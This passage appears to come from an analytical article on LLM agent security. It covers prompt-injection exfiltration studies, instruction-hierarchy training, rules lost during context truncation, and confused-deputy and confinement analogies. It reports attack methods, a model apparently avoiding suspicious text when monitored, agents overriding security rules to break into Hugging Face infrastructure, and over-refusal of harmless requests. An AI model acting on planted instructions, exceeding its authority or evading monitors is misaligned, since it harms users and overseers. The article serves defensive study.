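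Data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those, the user received a harmless answer with no sign of the leak, so a safety test that examined only the agent's answers would have missed them. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the planted instruction caused the leaks.

Lan and colleagues then took one of the most successful combinations and tried different controls, with 30 runs for each:

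| Control | Where it acts | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 30 |
| Rule against obeying web pages | Prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | Prompt | 30 | 30 |
| Rule and tags together | Prompt | 17 | 17 |
| List of permitted sites | Network | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | Network | 25 | 0 |

With a list of permitted sites in place, the agent still tried to send the secret every time, but the software blocked every attempt. A rule in the prompt can only make the model less likely to try, while the software enforces the list whatever the model decides.

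But the test was easy for the network controls. Lan and colleagues chose a server that was clearly not on the list, and the address filter's suspicious words included one from the address their attacks used. Two other filters, which checked outgoing requests for secrets, also let nothing through, but those results are hard to interpret. The share of runs with an attempt fell from 100% to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other, even though such filters act only after the model has written a request. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious text when monitoring is active, but they describe nothing that would have revealed the monitoring to the model.

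They also argue that the 88% may understate the danger from larger models, which follow instructions more reliably and so might also follow planted ones more often. Ye and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since most of the models in one of their tests resisted plain planted commands. Lan and colleagues' experiment also favored the attacker, because the secret was already in the context and there was almost no system prompt. The 88% is best treated as a result for one small model in a setting that was easy to attack. The benefit of a permitted list should generalize better, because it doesn't depend on the model.

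The server and the agent were both part of a local test setup, so the study does not show that a company's network would have let the requests out. The disclosed attacks better show where a list of permitted sites fails. In EchoLeak, the data left through a permitted Microsoft service. In the GitHub demonstration, the data never left GitHub, which any list for the task would have to include. To stop that leak, software would have to track that the text came from a private repository and was going to a public one, as information-flow control attempts to do.

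## How does manipulated context defeat a rule the agent was given?

The office assistant's company wrote its rule against emailing outside addresses into the system prompt. There, the rule works only if it reaches the model intact and the model treats it as applicable and gives it more weight than anything in the context that conflicts with it. The company could instead have programmed its mail server to reject outside addresses. That check would run on every message the assistant tried to send, whatever the model had read.

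A rule can fail because another instruction competes with it, a false claim makes an exception seem to apply, or the software drops or distorts the rule when it shortens a long context.

### Competing instructions

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, measured how often models follow a higher-ranked requirement when a lower-ranked source gives a conflicting instruction. They ran 2,323 conflict tests on 32 model configurations, whose overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Compliance averaged 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, but 69.6% when text from a tool conflicted with the user's request.

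Among system-prompt rules, models were worst at following restrictions on which tools they could call. When a conflicting instruction came through a tool, several models were better at resisting instructions to take unauthorized actions than instructions to change the language or facts of a reply. Stricter wording in the system prompt helped only some models.

Some models don't favor the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares eight models and finds that some follow the system prompt over the user, some do the reverse, and some are unaffected by where an instruction appears. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations predicted which instruction it would follow. Altering those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. This was tested on only four conflicts, all about matters such as format and style.

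### Training models to rank instructions

The idea of training a model to rank instructions by source dates from 2024. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models treated every instruction as if it had an operating system's highest privileges. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's instructions and then outside content.

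The training data taught the model to treat compatible and conflicting instructions differently. In the compatible examples, a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, was split into parts placed at different levels of priority, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

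Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, express the ranking mathematically. Number the levels from the system prompt downward, and write $\mathcal{C}_i$ for the responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$. Before the model considers any instructions, every response is acceptable, and this full set is $F_0$. Each level then narrows the set:

$$F_i = F_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i$$

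If the two sets on the right have nothing in common, the acceptable set stays as it was, so $F_i = F_{i-1}$.

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one, and otherwise ignores it. Taken literally, this rule gives outsiders too much control. If a stranger's email asks for a calendar entry, the assistant can add the entry and still write the summary, so under this rule it should obey. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction found through browsing or tool use as conflicting with a higher-ranked one, but that would stop a cooking assistant from following a recipe. McCauley and colleagues give a tool's text no authority to issue new instructions, even when the model could still complete the original task. The three papers use the same ranking but disagree about which instructions from the lowest-ranked sources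 the model should follow.

To train a model on this policy, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks with a fixed higher-ranked rule, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short program to check whether the reply obeyed the rule. A second model wrote the lower-ranked message, tested it on the model in training and revised it, so the attacks became harder as the defense improved. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. Without those tasks, the trained model's helpfulness score was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

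The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check on each reply lowered the trained model's figure to 7.1%. The trained model did slightly worse on general chat quality. An automated attacker that kept learning against a frozen copy of the trained model succeeded more and more often, so further effort still helped the attacker.

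*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes a task's goal from the constraints on how to achieve it. It found that OpenAI's and NVIDIA's instruction-hierarchy training sets contained no conflicts between two goals. Yet a stranger who wants a file sent when the user wants a summary is trying to replace the user's goal with another.

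Chen and colleagues built 9,544 training examples in which the system message and the user message each ask the model to process the other as plain text. To measure the effect of training, they divided a model's performance when the messages conflict by its performance when they don't. Training raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, on tasks quite unlike the training examples. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models, and results from Guo and colleagues' automated attacker suggest that the gains could be smaller against such attackers.

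Other researchers propose more levels of priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and likens the ranking to a "no write up" rule, under which a less trusted source may not alter a more trusted one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a privilege number to any passage, even within a single message. Software could then rank a colleague's email above a stranger's, which the ordinary tool label cannot do. But the model still has to follow the ranking. When Laddha and colleagues gave their 14 open-weight models instructions with declared priorities, the results ruled out a compliance rate of 95% or higher among usable replies for every model, even with only two levels.

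### Why ranking does not settle false claims

Even a model that ranked sources perfectly could fail in the earlier brochure case, where an email contains a false claim that the company made an exception. The claim is a supposed fact rather than an order, and the assistant is meant to use facts from emails, since it couldn't summarize them otherwise.

Suppose the company's rule has a real exception for files that its legal department has approved. The set of responses that satisfy the system prompt, $\mathcal{C}_1$, then depends on whether approval exists. If the model believes a false report of approval, the model will judge that sending the file falls inside $\mathcal{C}_1$. It then finds no conflict between the rule and the action for the ranking to resolve. The ranking determines whose instructions prevail, but not whose statements to believe.

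False claims of role are easier to handle when the software records the role. Guo and colleagues tested attacks in which a lower-ranked message imitated a system message and handed authority to the attacker, and their trained model resisted these better than the original did. A model could use the message's genuine role marker to detect the imitation. The marker doesn't help when a customer claims to be the company's internal auditor, because it shows only that a user wrote the message.

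Laddha and colleagues cite two studies of how much such claims influence models. In one, appeals to a senior person's authority influenced models more than the system role did. In the other, seven of eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct trivia answers when a note presented as coming from a verified source supported a wrong answer. Answering trivia is different from deciding whether sending a file is permitted, but both require the model to decide whether to believe a label.

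An agent can wrongly believe that an instruction is authorized even when no attacker is involved. Chen and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents mistook messages from other agents for permission to override security rules in their system messages. Ranking instructions by source would have helped here, because the other agents had no authority to grant permission. It would have helped less if the messages had falsely reported that OpenAI's staff had granted permission.

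To check that kind of claim, the software needs a source that the person making the claim cannot edit. The company could keep approvals in a database that only its legal department can edit, and have the mail tool look there. An email about an approval could then prompt a check of the database, but would not count as proof.

### Rules that never reach the model

A rule can also fail without anyone arguing against it or lying about it. Models accept a limited amount of text, so agent software discards or summarizes older material during long tasks. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists poor maintenance of context among the threats that arise inside an agent, separately from prompt injection.

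*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies how an agent can lose a rule as its context grows. In the opening example, a software maintenance agent is told not to delete release files unless a verification succeeds. Comments, logs and notes pile up, and the rule is missing or weaker by the time the model decides what to delete. The study excludes hostile instructions that override the rule. An outsider may control only ordinary content, including its length, repetition and timing, and the same loss can happen without an outsider.

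Santos-Grueiro divides the losses into three families and tests for each by comparing the original rule with the context the model finally receives:

- In eviction, the rule is absent from that context.
- In semantic weakening, some version of the rule remains, but it permits an action that the original forbade. A summary might turn the condition about verification into general advice to delete files when appropriate. A summary that makes the rule stricter counts as a loss of usefulness instead.
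- In misbinding, the wording survives but now applies to the wrong thing. A rule about "this repository" can change its meaning if the conversation has moved on to another one.

The main experiment replayed records of real agent runs. They comprised 1,672 points at which an agent built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework called its model during customer-service tasks, and 324 points from five coding tasks in a framework called OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro placed a rule either in a protected part of the context or in an early, ordinary message, then varied the pressure on space:

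$$\rho = \frac{\text{length of the material competing for space}}{\text{space available for it}}$$

Above $\rho = 1$, the material no longer fits. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule survived intact.

| How the software shortens the context | Place of the rule | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.75$ | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=1.5$ | $\rho=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, message buffer | Ordinary message | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
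| AutoGen, keeps beginning and end | Ordinary message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops older material | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarizes older material | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, drops older material | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

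In these settings, whether a rule was kept depended on where it appeared. Rules in the system prompt would normally be protected, but a restriction that a user mentions at the start of a long task might not be. Two other settings kept every rule, but only by letting the context exceed its budget.

The losses under summarization are weaker evidence than the other losses. The replay used the recorded lengths of messages, not their text, so it appears to show when a summary would replace the rule but not how a real summary would word it. Misbinding had the weakest support of the three families and doesn't appear in these results, though a summary did misbind a rule in one small test on a local recording.

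The table also can't show how often real agents lose rules. In the original runs, Santos-Grueiro chose where to put the rule, and $\rho$ never rose above 0.113, so nothing overflowed.

An agent that loses a rule may still behave well, so the loss alone is not a policy bypass. In 90 test runs with five commercially hosted models, no model proposed a forbidden action, but the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs. If those 20 runs were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The tool descriptions also contained hints of the rule in every run, so the models could have inferred some of it.

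Supplementary tests did produce violations. In 24 pairs of runs on a document-sharing task, models disclosed forbidden information four times when the rule was missing and never when it was present, although the request was neutral. In a similar task about cloud access, there was one violation without the rule and none with it. Santos-Grueiro doesn't treat these results as proof that the missing rule caused the violations, because the tests also changed how the software assembled the context.

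A larger set of supplementary runs shows that a rule's presence isn't enough either. Six commercial models proposed forbidden actions in 28.0% of runs when the software cut off old text, and in 13.7% when it repeated the exact rule at the end. For three small open models, repeating the rule was worse than cutting off old text, with rates of 34.5% and 25.0% respectively. Rates also varied widely between models, with 6.5% of runs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.4% for GPT-4o mini.

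Lost rules have a simpler fix than false claims. Before each call to the model, software can check that every applicable rule fits into the context, and stop the agent if one doesn't. In 48 simulated cases designed to strain the available space, repeating the applicable rules without this check was not enough: in 25 cases, the agent continued with some of them missing. With the check, it stopped in all 25. The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops in the middle of a task.

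### Manipulated memory

Saved memory can carry false claims, as well as planted instructions, into later sessions. Suppose the office assistant reads the email about the made-up exception and saves a note that the printing firm is allowed to receive files. The note is in the assistant's own words and may not show that the claim came from an outsider, so the rule can fail again whenever the software retrieves the note.

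The SalesBleed attack on Salesforce's agents persisted in a similar way, because the planted record stayed in the customer database. Salesforce's fixes limit what an agent can do after reading such a record, but they don't remove records already planted.

Attacks on agents' memories, such as the one on Google's Gemini, are also public. Constantin lists poisoned memory as one of four weaknesses in AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

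Whether a model follows a saved note over a user's instruction can depend on where the developer places the note. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicts between the two. When both were in the same message, models followed whichever came first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. A developer who moves notes to a different part of the context may therefore unintentionally change whether they override the user.

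Santos-Grueiro points out that an agent with uncorrupted memory can still lose a rule when the software assembles the next context. Protecting the memory store would therefore not protect the rules.

### Is a rule in a prompt a security control?

The failures above support OWASP's advice not to rely on hidden instructions alone for authorization. Santos-Grueiro recommends enforcing the rules again in code just before each action, using a check known as a reference monitor. In the supplementary tests, such a monitor stopped every forbidden action the models proposed. This result was guaranteed, however, because the same formal rules defined both which actions were forbidden and which ones the monitor blocked.

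The argument for leaving some rules to the model is that nobody can write all of them as code. Code can compare an address with a list, but it is harder to write code that decides whether an unusual cleanup request covers a particular file, or whether a customer's complaint deserves an exception to the refund policy. Siu and colleagues argue that defenses which ignore circumstances must either block legitimate work or let attacks through, since the same deletion can be cleanup or sabotage. Santos-Grueiro partly agrees, since the model may have to judge whether a condition has been met before any monitor sees the proposed action.

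Prompt rules can also have a large effect. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, their trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of tests, compared with 6.6% for the original model, and remained about as helpful. The tests used difficult conversations meant to represent real use of OpenAI's products. In one published example, the request's purpose could have been harmless or harmful, and a fixed list of forbidden words would handle such a request badly.

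Much of the disagreement is about whether a control has to withstand repeated attempts. In Guo and colleagues' test with human attackers, only 0.4% of attempts against the trained model succeeded. But the attackers averaged about 52 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. A prompt rule that lowers the failure rate per attempt helps against honest mistakes, but it protects less against an outsider who can keep sending emails.

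The company could split the rule between its mail server and the assistant. The server could reject any outside address that isn't on a list only staff can edit, and the assistant could judge which files are suitable for the recipients on that list. The assistant then couldn't send a brochure to a new printing firm until an employee added the firm. A false claim in an email could not add a recipient to the list, but it could still mislead the assistant about which file to send.

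## Is an LLM agent a confused deputy?

The two cases match closely. Tymshare's compiler could write to files that its customers could not, and it took a file name from a customer. The office assistant can read and send files that a stranger cannot, and it takes in text from a stranger. Neither outsider has to break into anything, because the operating system or the mail server receives a valid request from a program permitted to make it. The assistant's authority is also ambient, meaning that its mail tool sends from the user's address regardless of which text in the context led to the call.

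*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy problem. It divides an agent system into five layers: the human user (layer 0), the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools (layer 4). In a prompt injection, text that arrives through the tools gains the user's authority.

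Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one map of who gave authority to whom in an agent system and another of where information came from and where it can go. A mailbox appears on both, since the agent needs authority to open it and its contents may include hostile instructions. An ordinary permission check uses only the authority map, which shows that the user's assistant may send mail. The information map would show that a stranger's email prompted the assistant to send a particular message.

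### Where the mistake happens

Hardy's compiler and an LLM fail at different points. The compiler's programmers knew whose authority each write should use, but the compiler, in Hardy's words, "had no way of expressing these intents", so a better interface was enough to solve the problem.

A better interface would help the office assistant less. Suppose the mail tool required every call to state whose authority it was using. The model would have to fill in that field after reading the stranger's email, so it could wrongly name the user when it was following the stranger's instructions.

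Lan and colleagues instead write that the ambiguity in the classical problem is about which principal the deputy serves, while for an agent it is about what the principal intended. This describes part of the agent's difficulty well. A user who asks for a summary of a web page has implicitly asked for some network requests, and the agent has to work out which ones. But it doesn't describe Hardy's compiler, whose programmers were in no doubt about either question. An agent may also mistake the stranger's words for the user's, or recognize them as the stranger's and wrongly conclude that the user would want them followed. Perfectly reliable role labels would prevent only the first mistake.

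Attribution is even harder when agents work in a chain. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes an agent with few permissions that retrieves outside text, summarizes it, and forwards the summary to an agent with more permissions. The second agent receives the summary from another agent in the pipeline, and the original wording may be gone. Tymshare's compiler, by contrast, received the file name directly from the customer.

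### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C made the best-known case for comparing LLMs to confused deputies. The post is mainly a warning to developers who see prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection and expect a similar fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare because developers learned to keep commands and input separate. David C sees no equivalent for LLMs and suggests treating each one as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. An LLM may therefore be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

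This argument draws a conclusion about whole systems from a premise about one component, that current LLMs enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The experiments on role labels support this premise. Detecting attacks, marking outside text and training models to prefer certain sources all add a distinction that the underlying process doesn't enforce. David C is more cautious about future models than the word "inherently" suggests, and writes only that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

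The conclusion holds for many systems but not all. If the office assistant had no tool for sending mail and no other outgoing channel, a stranger's email could still mislead the model completely, but it couldn't get a file out. David C relies on the same distinction between a misled model and an unsafe system when recommending safeguards outside the LLM that work the same way every time, whatever the model produces. David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

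*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how much can be guaranteed about a system without any guarantee about the model. It defines a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label that follows it through each step of a program. The paper then proves noninterference, which means roughly that data on one side of a boundary can't affect results on the other. One version of the theorem holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The proofs are written in Lean, so a computer checks each step, and they cover the actual program that calls the model.

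This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a confusable component must make the whole system confusable. It is limited technically because the theorem doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes, and practically because users often want interference, as when a cooking assistant follows a stranger's recipe. David C's conclusion is therefore strongest for general-purpose assistants, which have to let outside text shape actions that matter. For those, David C suggests estimating the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

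### A dishonest user or a stranger

Writers mean different things when they call an agent a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases where an authenticated user obtains, through the agent, something the user isn't allowed to access. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and uses its own permissions to answer.

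Other definitions cover an agent steered by a stranger's text. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a privileged component that misuses its authority because of input an attacker controls. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires manipulation through injected content, and sums up the result as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *DelegateGuard* (2026) has a broader definition that also counts using the authority for another party or another purpose. Including purpose matters when agents share work. If a legal assistant hands a confidential contract to a second agent for formatting, the second agent needs the contract only for that job.

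One pair of conditions can express both the user's case and the stranger's. Let $q$ be the party whose instruction the agent followed, $r$ the resource it used, and $R$ the set of permitted pairs, as in Siu and colleagues' scheme. The agent has lent $q$ authority that $q$ lacks if

$$(s_q, r) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (s_{\mathrm{agent}}, r) \in R.$$

Siu and colleagues require $q$ to be the authenticated user. They classify the stranger's case separately, as indirect prompt injection.

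Companies commonly limit an agent to the permissions of the user it is serving, but whether this precaution works depends on the choice of $q$. If $q$ is the user, the two conditions can never both hold, because the agent can use only resources that the user can also use. The employee who asks for the salaries gets nothing. Both conditions can still hold when $q$ is the stranger, because the user is allowed to read the confidential file and send mail, so the agent is too, but the stranger is not.

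| | Employee asks for salaries | Stranger's email asks for a file | Malicious site triggers a bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | Company's agent | User's agent | User's browser |
| Authority misused | The agent's own | The user's | The user's |
| Could the user do this directly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does limiting the deputy to the user's permissions help? | Yes | No | No |
| What a check needs to know | What the user may access | Whose text led to the call | Which site led to the request |

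Cross-site request forgery is therefore a closer precedent for the stranger's email than Hardy's compiler is. In both the forgery and the email, the user is authorized to take the action, but the request comes from someone else. A browser can tell the server which site a request came from, but the software around a model has no comparable record.

Under the rule from Willison and Bista, the agent could use a resource only if everyone whose text it was processing could use it, so the two conditions could not both hold for any $q$. This would stop the stranger, but it would also stop the assistant from checking the user's calendar to see whether a time the stranger proposed was free.

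Lan and colleagues suggest another precedent, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server send network requests that the attacker couldn't. They argue that the LLM version is more powerful, because the attacker can describe a goal in ordinary language without knowing how the tools work. That makes attacks easier to write but not necessarily more dependable, because an attacker can usually exploit a conventional flaw of this kind every time, while a model may not follow the attacker's instructions.

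A demonstration by the security company Quarkslab shows how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart. Its fictional medical assistant let a logged-in patient obtain another patient's records by asking for them. Adding a line to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient's records blocked the direct request, but not the same request placed inside a document for the assistant to read. Quarkslab fixed the problem in the tool, by having it check the requested record against the identity of the logged-in patient. In a shorter version of the fix, the model no longer supplied a patient number.

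Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem, not an AI problem. This is right for its own example, where a patient asked for something they had no right to see and the software could determine that from the login. But the same check would allow a stranger's document to make the assistant open the logged-in patient's own records. If the assistant could also send messages, it could send those records out while passing every permission check.

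### Unauthorized tool execution

Unauthorized tool execution fits the confused deputy comparison best of the three failures, because the agent uses its authority to carry out the wishes of someone who has less.

Mellafe Zuvic's audit shows that common software directly reproduces Hardy's problem. It covers the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three frameworks let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. The software might check that an account number has the right format, but not whether this agent should be paying that account.

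In one demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten model output that requested changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code ran the call against a simulated payment system. The demonstration therefore shows only what the software does after a model has gone wrong. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's access keys can restrict an agent to certain kinds of operation. The audit didn't cover Stripe's servers, which may make further checks.

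Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", which is confusing because Hardy uses "capability" in a narrower sense. Each of Hardy's capabilities covers one particular file, whereas the frameworks give the agent a tool that accepts any account number, much as Tymshare's license covered every file in a directory. Such a tool has the kind of broad authority that capabilities were supposed to replace.

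The payout account example is also closer to Hardy's story than the stranger's email is. Tymshare's customer was entitled to run the compiler and name a debugging file, and abused only the choice of name. Similarly, a website that supplies the payment method for a dinner order influences one argument of a call that the user wanted. The stranger who asks the office assistant to send a file has no right to give it any task, so that case is more like a malicious website's request forgery.

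People also disagree about which part of the system is the deputy. For David C it is the LLM, for Quarkslab it is the tool, and for Mellafe Zuvic it is the software that passes calls from one to the other. Each choice suggests a different place to fix the problem. The LLM alone is an odd candidate because it only produces text and has no authority over anything. The compiler corresponds to the whole agent, including the model that chooses an action and the software that holds the passwords. One can still expect that agent to block the call, even if the model remains confusable.

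Some unauthorized calls don't fit the confused deputy pattern. Nobody was trying to make the cooking assistant buy a skillet, and in the Claude for Chrome flaw, the browser extension was the misled deputy, not the model.

### Exfiltration and the confinement problem

Many data thefts also fit the confused deputy pattern. In EchoLeak, Copilot had permission to read an employee's files, and an outsider's email led it to leak their contents. But the comparison focuses on the agent's permission to read the files, which was proper. The confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking data it is allowed to read, better describes the failure.

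*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, called a service. Existing protections could keep the service away from the customer's other data but couldn't stop it from passing on the data it needed for its work. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. Lampson points out that a service that gives wrong answers leaves evidence of its failure, while a leak usually leaves none. Lan and colleagues found the same with their agent, whose answers seldom revealed a leak.

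Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds of channel, and agents have counterparts for at least two of them:

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that others can read | A file that the service's owner collects later | A public code repository |
| Legitimate channel | Information encoded in the customer's bill | Private data in the address of an image |
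| Covert channel, never meant to carry information | The service's effect on the computer's speed | Not needed in EchoLeak, the GitHub demonstration or SalesBleed |

An image address is in the same category as the bill because it has a legitimate use. The browser needs it to load the image, just as the customer needs the bill.

Lampson proposes that a confined program may call another only if the other is trusted not to leak or is itself confined, because he considers the simplest rule that guarantees confinement, a ban on calling any other program, impractical. Microsoft's list of permitted sites in EchoLeak did not meet his condition, because the forwarding service on it was neither confined nor safe to trust. Lampson also requires that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. An agent with a memory violates that requirement by design, as the cooking assistant did when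 it repeated one user's grocery budget to another.

Lampson proposes letting the caller determine what goes into legitimate channels. He admits that this sounds absurd for a bill, but compares it to a purchase order, where the buyer states the price and the seller may decline. Similarly, the office assistant's user would choose the recipient and attachment before the model reads any email. That would work for a planned message, but not when the user wants the assistant to find the right recipient in the mailbox.

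Lampson describes confinement as a constraint imposed on a running program, not a property of the program, so it applies whether the program is hostile, deceived or careless. Confinement therefore describes accidental leaks better than the confused deputy does. No outsider led the coding agents to publish internal screenshots, but a barrier between the agents and public repositories would have stopped them.

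*Kairos* (2026) applies the idea to a whole agent. It places the model, tools, memory and any programs they start inside one boundary and assumes that everything inside may be fully hostile. All effects on the outside world have to pass through a small set of channels that a monitor controls. The one exception is the connection to a model that runs on a provider's servers, since the provider has to receive the context, including private data. *Kairos* treats that connection as internal and assumes that the provider isn't working with the attacker. Lampson had to make a similar assumption about the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs other programs and can't itself be confined.

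Even a very narrow channel may carry something damaging. Lampson suggests that a customer who can accept some leakage could limit the capacity of covert channels, since closing them completely may be expensive. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting the amount of information need not limit the harm, because the parties can use the little capacity available for the facts that matter most. For example, a single yes or no can reveal whether a company will accept a takeover offer. Schroeder de Witt is concerned with capable agents that develop shared conventions for covert communication, which is a more demanding scenario than an attack through a stranger's email, but the point about small leaks applies whenever an attacker can choose which fact gets out.

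Confinement also fits LLM agents imperfectly. Lampson's service should disclose information only to its caller, and an assistant that only summarizes documents could meet that standard. The office assistant has to send mail, so its user wants some information to reach some people. The software then has to determine both where information may go and who ordered its release, and the confused deputy remains the better model for the second question.

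### Policy bypass, the reference monitor and deception

Only some policy bypasses fit the confused deputy pattern. A customer who talks a service agent into revealing a secret pricing formula gets information that the customer isn't allowed to access, so even Siu and colleagues' narrow definition covers this case. In the brochure case, the assistant breaks the company's rule about what assistants may send, but it doesn't lend anybody authority they lack, because the user is allowed to send the brochure and the printing firm is allowed to have it.

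The company's mistake was to rely on the model to enforce that rule. The classical alternative is a reference monitor, which James Anderson described in 1972. It sits between programs and everything they might use, and checks each attempted access against a record of what is permitted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) restates Anderson's three requirements for agents: the monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify.

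A rule in a prompt meets none of these requirements. Software may drop the rule before an access takes place, an email can change how the model applies it, and nobody can inspect a model with billions of parameters to confirm that it will always apply the rule. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which evaluates agents as if they were operating systems, concludes that the reference monitor "cannot live in the prompt", because untrusted data in the same input can override a rule however carefully it is worded.

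*Ring-0 by Default* also separates a degraded boundary, which holds only while the model complies, from a missing one, where nothing checks an action before it takes effect. The office assistant's rule is a degraded boundary, and part of the danger is that on most days it would look just like a working one. For a bypass of this kind, "missing reference monitor" is a more useful diagnosis than "confused deputy" because it identifies what the company failed to build.

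Moving the check outside the model isn't always enough. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, the check also has to cover every path to the resource, and if the monitor is a model, it still receives text that the agent controls. A monitor made of ordinary code has a different weakness because it needs to be given the relevant facts. If it relies on the model to report whether the legal department has approved a file, an email that falsely claims approval can cause the model to give the monitor a false report.

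A false claim of approval resembles the deception of a person more than either computing problem. A clerk who acts on a forged memo from the legal department knows whom they work for and which rule applies, but wrongly believes the memo is real. If it were, they would be following the rule correctly. Offices guard against this by having clerks confirm unusual permissions with the supposed author. LLMs may need more help than clerks to do this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that confused deputy failures can affect many processes that don't involve AI, but that LLM agents are especially susceptible because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

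Comparing an agent to a person understates how easily an attacker can practice. An attacker gets few tries at deceiving a particular clerk, who may become suspicious and warn colleagues. But the same model may serve thousands of companies, and a failed attempt in one conversation has no effect on the next unless someone is watching the logs.

### The Instagram account takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted account recovery tool. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on April 17 and went undiscovered until May 31. News outlets had reported that hackers got the support chatbot to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, which let them reset the passwords. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*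 (2026) called the chatbot a confused deputy because it apparently had permission to change accounts but no way to verify who owned them.

Meta, which owns Instagram, gave a different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The letter states that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate part of the code kept the system from checking whether the email address in a request matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent the password reset link to the attacker. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that used it from takeover. The letter describes its count of 37 affected users in Nebraska as an upper limit, because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. This Week in Security reports that the hackers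 could also take over accounts linked to the stolen one.

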